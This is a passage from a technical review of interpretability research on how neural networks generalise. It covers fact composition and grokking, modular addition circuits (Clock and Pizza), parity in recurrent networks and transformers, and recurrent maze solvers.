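- At the "born-in" position, the activation at layer 5 encodes only the relation "born-in". Changing Ada or "spouse" has no effect on it.
- Layers 5 to 8 combine the two activations, retrieve Ben's birthplace and output Chile.

Before grokking, the logit lens already decoded Ben at layer 5, although that activation had very little effect on the answer. A probe for the bridge entity would therefore have suggested two-step reasoning too early. Ben appears there because the network processes text from left to right, which makes its activations at "spouse" the same as when it answers the atomic question "Who is Ada's spouse?"

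Wang and colleagues conclude that the network first memorises most inferred facts directly and builds the second step later. They explain the switch by the number of facts each method has to store. Memorising everything takes about 314,000 entries, made up of 40,000 atomic facts and 274,000 inferred ones. The two-step circuit needs only 78,000, which are the 40,000 atomic facts in the lower layers and a second copy of the 38,000 practised ones in the upper layers. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and stronger weight decay made grokking faster.

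*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports a different result for transformers that share weights between layers. Networks that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path on in-distribution data as those that had, and grokking brought memorised facts into an existing structure. The difference in design may explain the disagreement.

### Two stores of facts

Let F(x, r) be the lookup in the lower layers and G(x, r) the lookup in the upper layers. The intended rule applies one lookup twice:

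t = F(F(h, r₁), r₂)

The network instead computes:

t = G(F(h, r₁), r₂)

Training makes G agree with F on every fact that serves as the second step of a trained inference, which in the main experiment includes all the practised facts. F also learns the answer for each unpractised fact, but no training example depends on G's output for that fact. Adding the 2,000 missing facts to the upper layers would use up weights without reducing the error on any training example.

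The conference version of the study, *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, directly checks the first half of the circuit. On OOD inputs, the two activations at layer 5 still encode the bridge entity and the second relation. The upper layers therefore receive the right information but lack the fact needed to answer.

In the comparison network, the lower layers retrieve both values in parallel at the positions of the two entities, and the upper layers only compare them. A single store holds all the facts, so the network can compare them whether or not training used them in an inference.

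If this explanation is right, only the second fact in a composition should need practice. The original OOD test could not show this, because both facts in each composition were unpractised. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the four combinations of practised and unpractised facts separately in a similar network.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new inferences |
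|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Rises later in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance throughout |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance throughout |

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) narrows the requirement further. During training, the network saw some facts on their own and as the first step of two-step inferences, but never as the second step. It still failed on inferences that needed those facts as the second step, while its performance on other questions was unaffected.

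The upper layers learn nothing useful from the atomic facts, even though they take part in answering atomic questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the question is just "Where was Ben born?", the lower layers have already found Chile, so the upper layers only have to pass it on. A linear map from the layer-5 activation predicted the final activation almost perfectly for atomic questions, but much less accurately for two-step questions, where the upper layers have to bring in information from another position.

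### Repairing the second step

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by making the last four layers use the same weights as the first four. The network could then use its stored facts in either step. It began to succeed on the OOD test, although much more slowly than on the ID test. This is what the explanation predicts, but sharing also halves the number of separate layer weights, which might have helped for some other reason.

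Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, largely rule that out. They trained a block of four layers and varied how many times the network ran it. With one pass, the network failed completely at combining unpractised facts. With two passes and no additional weights, it learned to combine them after about 7,000 epochs (full runs through the training data). With four passes, it needed about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as the two-pass version, stayed at zero accuracy. The benefit therefore comes from reusing the same layers, not from having fewer weights or doing more computation.

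Zhang and colleagues tested a more targeted repair that keeps the ordinary design. They continued training only the upper layers of a trained network on unpractised atomic facts, presented as internal activations, the form in which those layers receive a bridge entity during two-step reasoning. The additional training contained no two-step examples, yet accuracy rose substantially on both of the combinations that had failed. This is probably the best evidence that the network already had a usable procedure but its upper layers lacked the necessary facts.

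Wang and colleagues attributed the failure to the transformer's design, which does not let layers share what they store. That seems too strong. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that models similar to GPT-2 combined unpractised facts when the training data presented atomic facts in the position that the model uses for the second step. An ordinary transformer can therefore learn to combine unpractised facts, but it can fit the usual training data without doing so.

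It is less clear how far this explains failures in large language models. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which models were substantially less accurate on two-step questions than on one-step questions, and the gap remained in larger models. But nobody can easily list which facts a large model has practised as second steps. A model that writes out its reasoning can also avoid the problem, because once it has written "Ben", the name enters the lower layers as an ordinary token.

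### Does the network have the algorithm?

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, describe two possible reasons why a network fails on new combinations. It may have the right algorithm but miss a symmetry, so it does not treat a new item like the familiar ones. Or it may lack the right algorithm and have only a collection of patterns that indicate when to produce each output, in which case new combinations need new weights.

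They investigated this with weight masks. To fit a mask, they freeze a trained network and learn which weights to keep for a chosen task, with a penalty for each weight kept. In the two-bit example, a mask fitted only to (0,0) and (1,1) has to keep the single weight that copies the first bit, so that network still works on all four inputs. But the network with two intermediate units uses separate detectors for separate patterns, so the mask can remove h₂ and leave only the AND circuit.

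The main test used SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which the network translates into "JUMP JUMP". In one standard split, "jump" appears alone in the training set and in combinations only in the test set. Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, including combinations with "jump", so both networks had evidence that "jump" behaves like other verbs. They then fitted masks using only the split's training set. The masks should have preserved any general rule for combining verbs, because the training commands also need it. But the masked networks did much worse on the "jump" combinations, and the LSTM lost almost half of the output-layer weights for JUMP. Networks trained on mathematics problems similarly did worse on hard problems when the masks were fitted using easy ones.

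Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks relied on patterns. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the penalty favours small solutions. A mask could discard a general rule if the network also contains a smaller mechanism that is good enough for the simpler commands.

By the same distinction, the network that composes facts seems closer to having the right algorithm but missing a symmetry, namely that a fact stays the same whether it comes first or second. The network can combine practised facts in ways that were not in its training data, and it can use unpractised facts as first steps. Its upper layers can also use new second-step facts after training on those facts alone.

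Csordás and colleagues link the right algorithm to reuse, where the same weights perform an operation wherever it occurs. The composition network uses its second lookup for many different inferences, but it has separate weights for the first and second lookups. Csordás and colleagues found the same kind of duplication in networks that add two separate pairs of numbers. After they removed the weights needed for the first sum, a feedforward network still got 94% of the second sums right, and an LSTM got essentially all of them right.

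Applying a weight mask to the composition network could also mislead. If the inferences used to fit the mask left out certain second-step facts, the mask would probably delete the upper-layer copies of those facts, and accuracy on them would fall. That would show that the network stores facts individually, as any network must when the facts are random, but it would be little evidence of whether the network's procedure is general. Describing the network as having a two-step procedure with an incomplete second store is more informative than answering that question yes or no.

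### A circuit that applies functions to new arguments

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) examines a small transformer that learns functions from examples in its prompt. A prompt might state that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that `B S D` gives "pink blue pink". The model then has to work out what `A S B` gives.

The circuit first replaces each colour in the example with the position of its argument. Pink comes from D, the third symbol, and blue comes from B, the first, so the function becomes the pattern 3, 1, 3. In the question, the first symbol stands for red and the third for blue, so the pattern gives "blue red blue". This procedure doesn't depend on which colours or symbols appear. The network answered 94% of 2,000 held-out problems correctly.

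The researchers tested the circuit by swapping the position information of two arguments inside the network. The attention head that selects the output shifted towards the other colour, as predicted, while random shuffles had no such systematic effect. Overall accuracy fell only to 76%, because other heads perform part of the same function.

This network avoids the storage problem because its prompt supplies every definition it needs. But the held-out problems came from the same random generator as the training problems, so the 94% is an in-distribution result, comparable to the composition network's success on new combinations of practised facts. When Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol from the middle to the front, turning `A S B` into `S A B`, accuracy fell to chance. This failure is unsurprising, since the circuit appears to locate each argument by comparing its position with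 the function symbol's.

### Recovering a withheld XOR entry

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) sets a harder test. A two-layer transformer learned to predict a row of bits that changes at each time step. Each bit's next value is the XOR of its current value and those of its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. This rule has eight entries, one for each three-bit pattern. Gray withheld one entry by ignoring the network's error wherever its pattern occurred, so the pattern still appeared in the network's input but the network never received the correct output for it.

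Predicting the withheld entry from its similarity to the others gives the wrong answer. If the withheld pattern is 110, whose output is 0, the three patterns that differ from it by one bit have output 1, the three that differ by two bits have output 0, and the one that differs by three bits has output 1. Suppose each pattern counts towards its own output with weight w₁, w₂ or w₃, depending on how many bits differ, and closer patterns never count for less than distant ones. The right answer's margin is then 3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃, which is never positive.

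Some of the transformers nevertheless recovered the entry. After 50 epochs, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. Gray then trained networks for 220 epochs on the six patterns that had failed every time, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All ten seeds succeeded on four of these patterns, while three succeeded on the fifth and four on the sixth.

Gray analysed two networks that were always right on the withheld entry. A linear probe read the XOR with 57% accuracy after the first layer, where guessing gives about 50%, and with 98% accuracy after the second. Removing the second layer's contribution reduced accuracy on the withheld entry to zero. Gray also fitted a polynomial to the networks' outputs and found the interaction terms that XOR requires. The polynomial has eight coefficients for eight possible inputs, so it could fit any function of three bits. It confirms which function the networks compute, which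 is all Gray claims, but not how they compute it.

These networks could learn the missing entry because the training data constrained it indirectly. They were trained over four consecutive time steps, using each prediction as input for the next. A wrong value for the withheld pattern therefore caused errors one step later, at positions where the network was corrected. Gray showed that at least two time steps are needed to determine the missing outputs, and that two are enough. For a related rule with 8 of 32 entries withheld, average accuracy on those entries was 96.7% with multi-step training. With single-step training it was 63.1%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer.

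Unpractised facts in the composition task have no indirect constraint of this kind, because no training example depends on what the upper layers would retrieve for them. Wang and colleagues provided such a constraint in a harder version of their comparison task. They withheld some entities' attribute values completely but trained the network on comparisons between those entities and others whose values were in the training data. The network inferred most of the missing values and scored 99.3% on new comparisons between two entities whose values were both withheld.

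## Modular addition and parity: finite and endless sets of inputs

Gray's XOR rule has eight entries, so a researcher can check a network's answer to every one. Modular addition has a longer but still finite list of inputs. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, has infinitely many inputs because the string can be any length. Researchers have concluded that networks learned an algorithm for modular addition and for parity, but the two conclusions need different evidence. A researcher can test every answer in modular addition, which leaves open how the network computes them. Parity can only be tested up to some length, so a claim about every length has to rest partly on the network's mechanism.

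### Completing a table

Modular addition adds two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeps the remainder after division by p, the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. There are p² possible input pairs.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs and tested it on all the rest. In another case of grokking, it fitted the training pairs quickly but did badly on the others until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

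The test pairs were new to the network but still in-distribution. Each number appeared in roughly 34 training pairs as the first input and 34 as the second, so the training data covered about 30% of each row and column of the addition table, and the test pairs were the remaining entries. A perfect test score shows that the network completed the table, but not that it can extrapolate, because the table contains every possible input. The network has no token for the number 200, for example. Still, filling in the missing 70% takes more than memorization, and Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was doing.

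### The Fourier method

The network places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/p. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), and adding 1 to a moves the point k/p of a full turn. Adding p brings it back to where it started, which is why circles suit modular arithmetic. Each value of k gives a different circle, or frequency. The network adds a and b by adding their angles:

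1. The embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers, supplies cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb.
2. The attention heads and the neurons after them combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes the score cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
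4. The network does this at several frequencies, adds the scores and picks the candidate with the highest total.

The main network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). One would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.998, which leaves almost no room for error. With several frequencies, a wrong answer that scores nearly as high as the right one at one frequency usually scores much lower at others.

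Cosines at these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores across all 12,769 pairs. In ablations, removing any one of the five from the scores made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas left accuracy unchanged. Because the researchers could compare the formula with the network on every possible input, there is much less risk that the explanation holds only on the training inputs, as one did in the two-bit example.

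The circuit formed long before it affected the network's answers to new pairs. Between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the network came to rely on the five frequencies for its training answers, while its error on the test pairs stayed flat. Test accuracy rose only afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Its networks were trained on modular addition data with so many wrong labels that some scored only 0.40%. The waves in those networks' weights still had correctly related phases (starting positions), and idealised networks built from these phases scored 95.8%. The researchers supplied the clean wave shapes for the idealised networks. The trained weights therefore contained much of the information the algorithm needs, but the trained networks were not necessarily carrying it out.

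### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks do not always use this method. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with p = 59. One had ordinary attention and used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention, so it could not use attention to multiply a quantity from a by a quantity from b, and it used a method they call the Pizza.

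Both methods start by placing a and b on a circle. The Pizza then takes the midpoint between the two points, which only requires addition. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the large brackets is a direction that depends only on a + b. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to work out which line, as if finding the right slice of a pizza. The factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the other side of the centre. The network uses absolute values to treat both sides alike, and ordinary neurons can compute these easily. At each frequency, the two methods give candidate c these scores:

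- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre, so every candidate scores close to zero.

The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed had three main circles, with k = 17, 3 and 44. For a = 30 and b = 4, a and b are 17 × 26/59 = 442/59 ≈ 7.49 turns apart on the k = 17 circle, so they are almost exactly opposite each other. The Pizza factor is |cos(442π/59)| = 0.027, and the right answer, 34, scores only 0.00015 higher than the next-best answers, 27 and 41. That margin would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the network only approximates the formula, and its errors can easily be larger.

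The table adds the other two frequencies, on the assumption that the network weights all three equally.

| k | Pizza factor | Score for 34 (right) | Score for 27 | Score for 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.33 | 0.53 |
| 44 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Total | | 0.90 | −0.24 | 0.82 |

At k = 17, the correct answer, 34, scores almost the same as 27, but the other frequencies rule out 27. With all the frequencies combined, the next-highest candidates are 14 and 54. The correct answer scores 0.07 higher than they do, about 500 times its margin at k = 17 alone.

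The trained network compensated in the same way. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain values of a − b. With three circles, it was 91.4%. The embedding also contained three weaker circles at twice the main frequencies. Doubling the frequency turns opposite points into neighbours, so the weaker circles work best on the pairs that the main ones handle worst. With all six circles, the network scored 100%.

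### What accuracy cannot show

Clock and Pizza networks can both answer every pair correctly, so their answers can't be used to distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them with two other measurements.

Distance irrelevance is how much the network's score for the right answer varies among pairs with the same a − b, divided by how much it varies across all pairs. A Pizza network's scores depend heavily on a − b, so the ratio should be low. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. The measurement uses only the network's outputs, but it needs the numerical scores as well as the chosen answers.

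Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza adds the two embeddings first, so the responses match. The Clock multiplies them, so the response to a change in one embedding depends on the other embedding. The average similarity between the responses was 99% for the Pizza network and 33% for the Clock network.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention. As the ordinary share increased, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a larger share. But only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

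### One algorithm or several

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the combined input to each group. In a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, these inputs formed the filled disc expected of a Pizza rather than the ring expected of a Clock. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers (a, b) activated each neuron most. With both constant and ordinary attention, a and b were equal or close in most of these pairs. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

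They also report that neither of the earlier measurements always separates networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention. This is weaker evidence, because a network's design is not its algorithm, and the two designs still differed a lot on gradient symmetricity. The disc in the published Clock network is a more serious problem for the original account, but it concerns one stage of the computation, so it doesn't by itself show that everything else is the same.

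McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give a more abstract description of what the methods have in common. The Chinese remainder theorem shows how to recover a number from several remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The networks seem to do an approximate version of this. Neurons at each frequency narrow the answer down to numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and combining the frequencies singles out one. In the example above, 34 and 27 are hard to tell apart at k = 17 but easier at k = 3.

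McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and observed this growth in trained networks. Their description fitted transformers and simpler feedforward networks, with one to four layers.

Quite different networks also use circles. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a few frequencies also dominate in recurrent networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image. Given pictures of two letters that stood for numbers, the model drew the letter for their sum. Its activations contained the products of sines and cosines that the Fourier method requires.

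The general strategy of adding angles therefore looks robust, while the division into Clock and Pizza depends more on which measurements researchers use. It is less clear how the networks with non-circular embeddings fit in. The disagreement is also partly about how detailed a description of a mechanism has to be, and whether only one description can be correct.

### Withholding whole tasks

Researchers can also use modular arithmetic for an OOD test by withholding whole tasks from training. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks of the form z = ax + by mod 29, where each of the 841 choices of (a, b) is a separate task. The prompt leaves out a and b. It contains up to 31 solved examples of one task, followed by a new x and y, and the network has to predict z. A test is ID if it uses new values of x and y on a trained task. A withheld task is OOD because no training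 example used its pair (a, b).

Networks trained on few tasks could solve only those tasks, apparently by matching the examples to a memorised list. They began to solve withheld tasks when trained on about 256 tasks. Their accuracy on the training tasks fell at the same time, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the networks had moved from recognising a task to working it out. The smallest network that could solve withheld tasks had two layers.

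In six-layer networks trained on 256 tasks, the ability was temporary. Accuracy on withheld tasks rose and then fell as training continued, so testing only the finished network would have missed it. The likely cause, according to He and colleagues, is competition between circuits that memorise tasks and circuits that work them out. A six-layer network has enough capacity to store 256 tasks, so memorisation can eventually dominate. Four-layer networks kept a better balance between the two, and with 512 tasks the general method prevailed even in six-layer networks. These results fit the explanation, but it is still a conjecture because the evidence for competition comes from accuracy and loss curves.

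The networks that solved withheld tasks used two methods. Suppose a = 2 and b = 3, and the prompt has shown that (1, 2) gives 8. The new input (3, 6) is three times (1, 2), so the answer must be 3 × 8 = 24. He and colleagues call this method Ratio Matching. It fails on (3, 7), which is not a multiple of (1, 2). But if the prompt has also shown that (0, 1) gives 3, the network can combine the two examples, since (3, 7) = 3 × (1, 2) + (0, 1), and answer 24 + 3 = 27. This second method is called Modular Regression. Four-layer networks switched from Ratio Matching to Modular Regression as the number of examples grew, while two-layer networks mostly kept using Ratio Matching.

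Ratio Matching is a heuristic that works equally well on trained and withheld tasks. Apart from (0, 0), the inputs fall into 30 groups of multiples, so the heuristic can answer about 29% of new inputs from ten random examples and about 65% from 31. A network could therefore score far above chance on withheld tasks without having a general method. He and colleagues could tell the two apart by plotting the network's answers for every possible (x, y) and checking which ones Ratio Matching could explain.

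### Parity at every length

Even with withheld tasks, the inputs for any one prompt come from a list of 841. Parity has infinitely many possible inputs, because a string of bits can be any length. In the streaming version, a network reads bits one at a time and outputs 1 if it has seen an odd number of 1s so far, and 0 otherwise. An exact solution needs only two states, even and odd, and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. A system with a finite set of states and rules for moving between them is called a finite automaton.

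van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network on this task. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step and carries information forward in a list of activations called its hidden state. Theirs had 100 units. They trained it on every string of up to ten bits, about 2,000 strings in total, and tested it on strings of up to 10,000 bits, which are OOD in length. The error fell to zero on the long strings too. It also fell at the same moment for all the lengths tested, instead of spreading gradually from 11 bits upwards.

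To explain this, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from the network at each stage of training. They treated each distinct hidden state as a state of the automaton and recorded which state each new bit led to. At first the network learned a tree, in which every string led to its own hidden state with its own output. A tree can fit all the training strings, but it ends at ten bits, so an eleventh bit leads to a hidden state whose output was never set in training.

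Hidden states began to merge at about the time the training error reached zero. If 011 and 000 share a hidden state, adding the same bits to both strings must produce the same outputs, because the network applies the same weights at every step. Once enough states have merged, every new bit leads to a state that already exists. The automaton is then finite, and the training strings reach all of its states. For parity, correct outputs on those strings guarantee correct outputs on strings of every length.

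Training doesn't directly reward a network for working on longer strings, so the merging needs an explanation. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute it to continuity, meaning that nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. If two strings need the same output and the network already gets one right, moving the other string's hidden state towards the first one's reduces the error.

Their analysis predicts that two states merge only if their correct outputs match after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 merged pairs in the experiment met this condition. The analysis also predicts that merging requires enough training data and small enough initial weights. When they varied both, every network fitted its training strings, but accuracy on 100-bit strings jumped from chance to 100% at a sharp boundary. Training accuracy therefore did not show whether a network had learned a tree or a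 finite automaton.

The final automaton had far more than two states, but a standard procedure for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state solution. This is good evidence that the network works on strings of every length, provided that the merged hidden states are identical or that small differences between them do not grow as more bits arrive. The tests on very long strings make such growth unlikely.

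The theory of why merging happens is more approximate, because it models two hidden states at a time and leaves out many other effects of training. However, Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results on tasks defined by randomly generated automata.

### Transformers on longer strings

Ordinary transformers process the whole string in a fixed number of layers, rather than carrying a single hidden state from one bit to the next. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes one way they can still compute parity. The first layer finds the parity of each pair of bits, the second combines the pairs into groups of four, and so on. For 10110100, the pairs give 1, 0, 1 and 0, the groups of four give 1 and 1, and the whole string gives 0. Eight bits need three layers and sixteen need four, so a three-layer network using this method can't compute the parity of a sixteen-bit string. The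 paper cites Liu and colleagues (2022) for the finding that transformers commonly develop such alternative and shortcut solutions.

*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) compared networks on several tasks that involve tracking a state, including parity, addition modulo 5 and following the order of three objects. On these tasks, transformers were exact on at most three in 1,000 strings longer than the training length, while an LSTM stayed exact on strings of 1,000 symbols.

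The transformer's design doesn't make this failure inevitable for parity. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve parity if the precision of its numbers grows slowly with the length of the string. It can do this by counting the 1s and checking whether the count is odd. But training on short strings doesn't determine how the network treats counts larger than any it has seen. As with the unpractised facts in two-step reasoning, part of the computation can stay wrong without adding to the training error.

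The account of merging doesn't transfer directly to transformers either. Van Rossem and Saxe examined a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction and found that its attention patterns merged during training, but its hidden activations showed no clear merging.

Tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements is harder than parity. *Debugging code world models* (2026) presents this task as a program that rearranges the values of five variables. According to a theorem in *The Lagrangian Brain*, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for series of every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of computational problems that most researchers believe to be different, are the same.

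In that study, transformers with two and six layers were exact on at most 14.4% of strings of length 40, a length within the training range. The LSTM was exact on 99.9% at that length but on only 85.8% at length 1,000. So a network that carries a state forward can still have learned an imperfect procedure, and near-perfect accuracy at training lengths may not reveal the flaw.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tested transformers that also carry information forward between steps. When each operation swapped objects, one such model gave the right final order after 256 operations 97% of the time. The ordinary transformer was right 0.85% of the time, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible orders. In the standard version of the task, however, no model averaged above 1.5% at that length. The study also reports that networks with perfect parity accuracy at training lengths could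 differ in accuracy on longer strings, depending on how their layers were arranged.

A transformer can also track a state by writing it down after each step and reading it back. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* reports that this lets transformers solve much longer problems when the states form a cycle, as they do in parity and modular addition. The method worked poorly for tracking rearrangements, although further training on the network's own longer solutions increased the length of problem the network could handle.

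## Mazes: larger grids, changed layouts and moved goals

Most tests of parity networks change only the length of the string, but tests on mazes can change the maze's size, its starting point, the position of its goal, or whether it contains loops. Researchers have studied these changes in networks that receive a picture of a maze and draw the path through it, and in networks that control an agent moving through the maze step by step.

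### Drawing the path by repetition

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, asked whether two published networks had learned an algorithm for solving mazes. Both networks repeat one computation, T. If d is the picture of the maze and u(j) is the set of activations after round j, then

u(j) = T(u(j−1), d)

After the last round, a separate step, P, turns the activations into a black-and-white picture of the path. T uses the same weights and receives the maze again in every round, so the network can run for more rounds on a larger maze without retraining.

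DT-Net runs for as many rounds as the user chooses, while PI-Net searches for a fixed point, a set of activations u* that T leaves unchanged (u* = T(u*, d)). Each network has about 780,000 weights. According to the study's 2024 preprint, both learned from the same 50,000 mazes on a 9×9 grid. None of these mazes contained a loop, so exactly one route joined any two points, and every starting point was a dead end. An answer counts as correct only if it is a valid path of the shortest possible length.

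| Change from the training mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Larger grids, up to 99×99 | 100% at every size after 3,000 rounds | Near perfect at smaller sizes, worse beyond 59×59 |
| 9×9, starting at any open position | 72% | 94% |
| Loops added | Falls rapidly | Falls almost identically |

DT-Net solved all 100 of the 99×99 mazes it was given, each with 121 times the area of a training maze. But on 9×9 mazes, it failed 28% of the time when the path could start anywhere, and extra rounds did not help. Some of those random starts were still dead ends, so its failure rate on starts with several neighbours must have been higher. Its success on larger mazes therefore did not predict how it would handle a change that looks trivial to a person.

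*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) distinguishes two ways a problem can be harder. It can need more steps at the same size, which extra rounds directly help with, or it can have a larger input, which also requires the computation itself to work at the new size. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports a solver trained on 30×30 mazes that found a valid path in all 1,000 mazes from a different generator, and a shortest path in 99.4% of them. Those mazes had different wall densities and corridor shapes but were the same size, so the result is good evidence about new layouts at 30×30 but tells us very little about larger grids.

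### Dead-end filling

DT-Net's mistakes on mazes with loops suggest that it had learned dead-end filling. This simple maze algorithm fills in any open square, other than the start and the goal, that has only one open neighbour, and repeats this until no such squares remain.

Suppose the route runs from the start through squares a and b to the goal, with a side branch from b to c to d. Square d has one open neighbour, so the algorithm fills it. This leaves c with one open neighbour, so the algorithm fills c too, and only the route remains. Removing the wall between d and a joins the four squares in a loop. Each then has at least two open neighbours, so the algorithm fills nothing and its output wrongly includes c and d.

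DT-Net also left loops in its output. Knutson and colleagues compared it with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, and the outputs matched 98.8% of the time. The matching errors are important because a maze without loops has only one right answer, so any network that solves it will give the same output as dead-end filling.

The match is more in what DT-Net computes than in how it computes it. Knutson and colleagues say that DT-Net "emulates" the algorithm, meaning that the two produce the same outputs. They distinguish this from agreement at every intermediate step, for which they cite some evidence from earlier work.

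All the mazes in this comparison also started at a dead end. Dead-end filling works from any starting point, because it fills the side branches wherever they begin, but DT-Net often fails when the start isn't a dead end. One possible explanation is that the network learned to treat any square next to the start as part of the path, because the start's only neighbour was always on the path in training. This shortcut works on loop-free mazes of every size as long as the start is a dead end. It would fit the drop in accuracy as the start had more neighbours, and the frequent errors at or next to the start. But it doesn't explain why some outputs were missing large parts of the path, and Knutson and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the failures.

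They also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with loops. They made the loops by taking a maze without any and opening each remaining wall with a fixed probability. A probability of 1% gives about 15% of the mazes at least one loop, which was enough to raise overall accuracy sharply, especially for DT-Net. But with more loops in the training mazes, the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger grids, and their outputs became harder to match to any algorithm.

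Among the new networks trained on mazes without loops, DT-Net did best on larger mazes, which it solved perfectly, while a simplified relative of PI-Net did best on mazes with loops.

### Fixed points and cycles

Earlier researchers had suggested that these networks handle larger mazes because the repeated computation settles to a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues checked whether it settles on 100 mazes at each of several sizes, using the activations from rounds 3,001 to 3,400. PI-Net always settled. DT-Net settled on only 15 of the 100 9×9 mazes and on none of the larger ones. It usually alternated between two sets of activations, and occasionally between two loops of activations.

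DT-Net nevertheless solved every maze in the size test, while PI-Net settled on every 69×69 maze and still got some wrong. Settling was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. The final step can turn many different activations into the same picture, so the activations can keep changing while the answer stays the same. A program that waited for the activations to stop changing would never stop DT-Net on most mazes.

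In another recurrent network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), failure to settle did affect the answers. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied a version trained only on extremely hard Sudoku puzzles. It solved 55% of new puzzles of this kind and kept the right answer once it had found it. But on puzzles with just one row missing, it remained stable only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed with a single empty cell. These easy puzzles were OOD because they had far fewer gaps than the training puzzles. Adding partly completed copies of the training puzzles to the training data removed the problem. HRM could also settle permanently on a wrong answer to a hard puzzle.

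The same design can behave differently on mazes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the share of valid paths rose from 24.7% to 88.7% after the first repeated update, then levelled off near 93%. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) also found that activations changed most at the first step, but cautions that decoding them does not show which positions influence later updates.

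### Cheese in a new place

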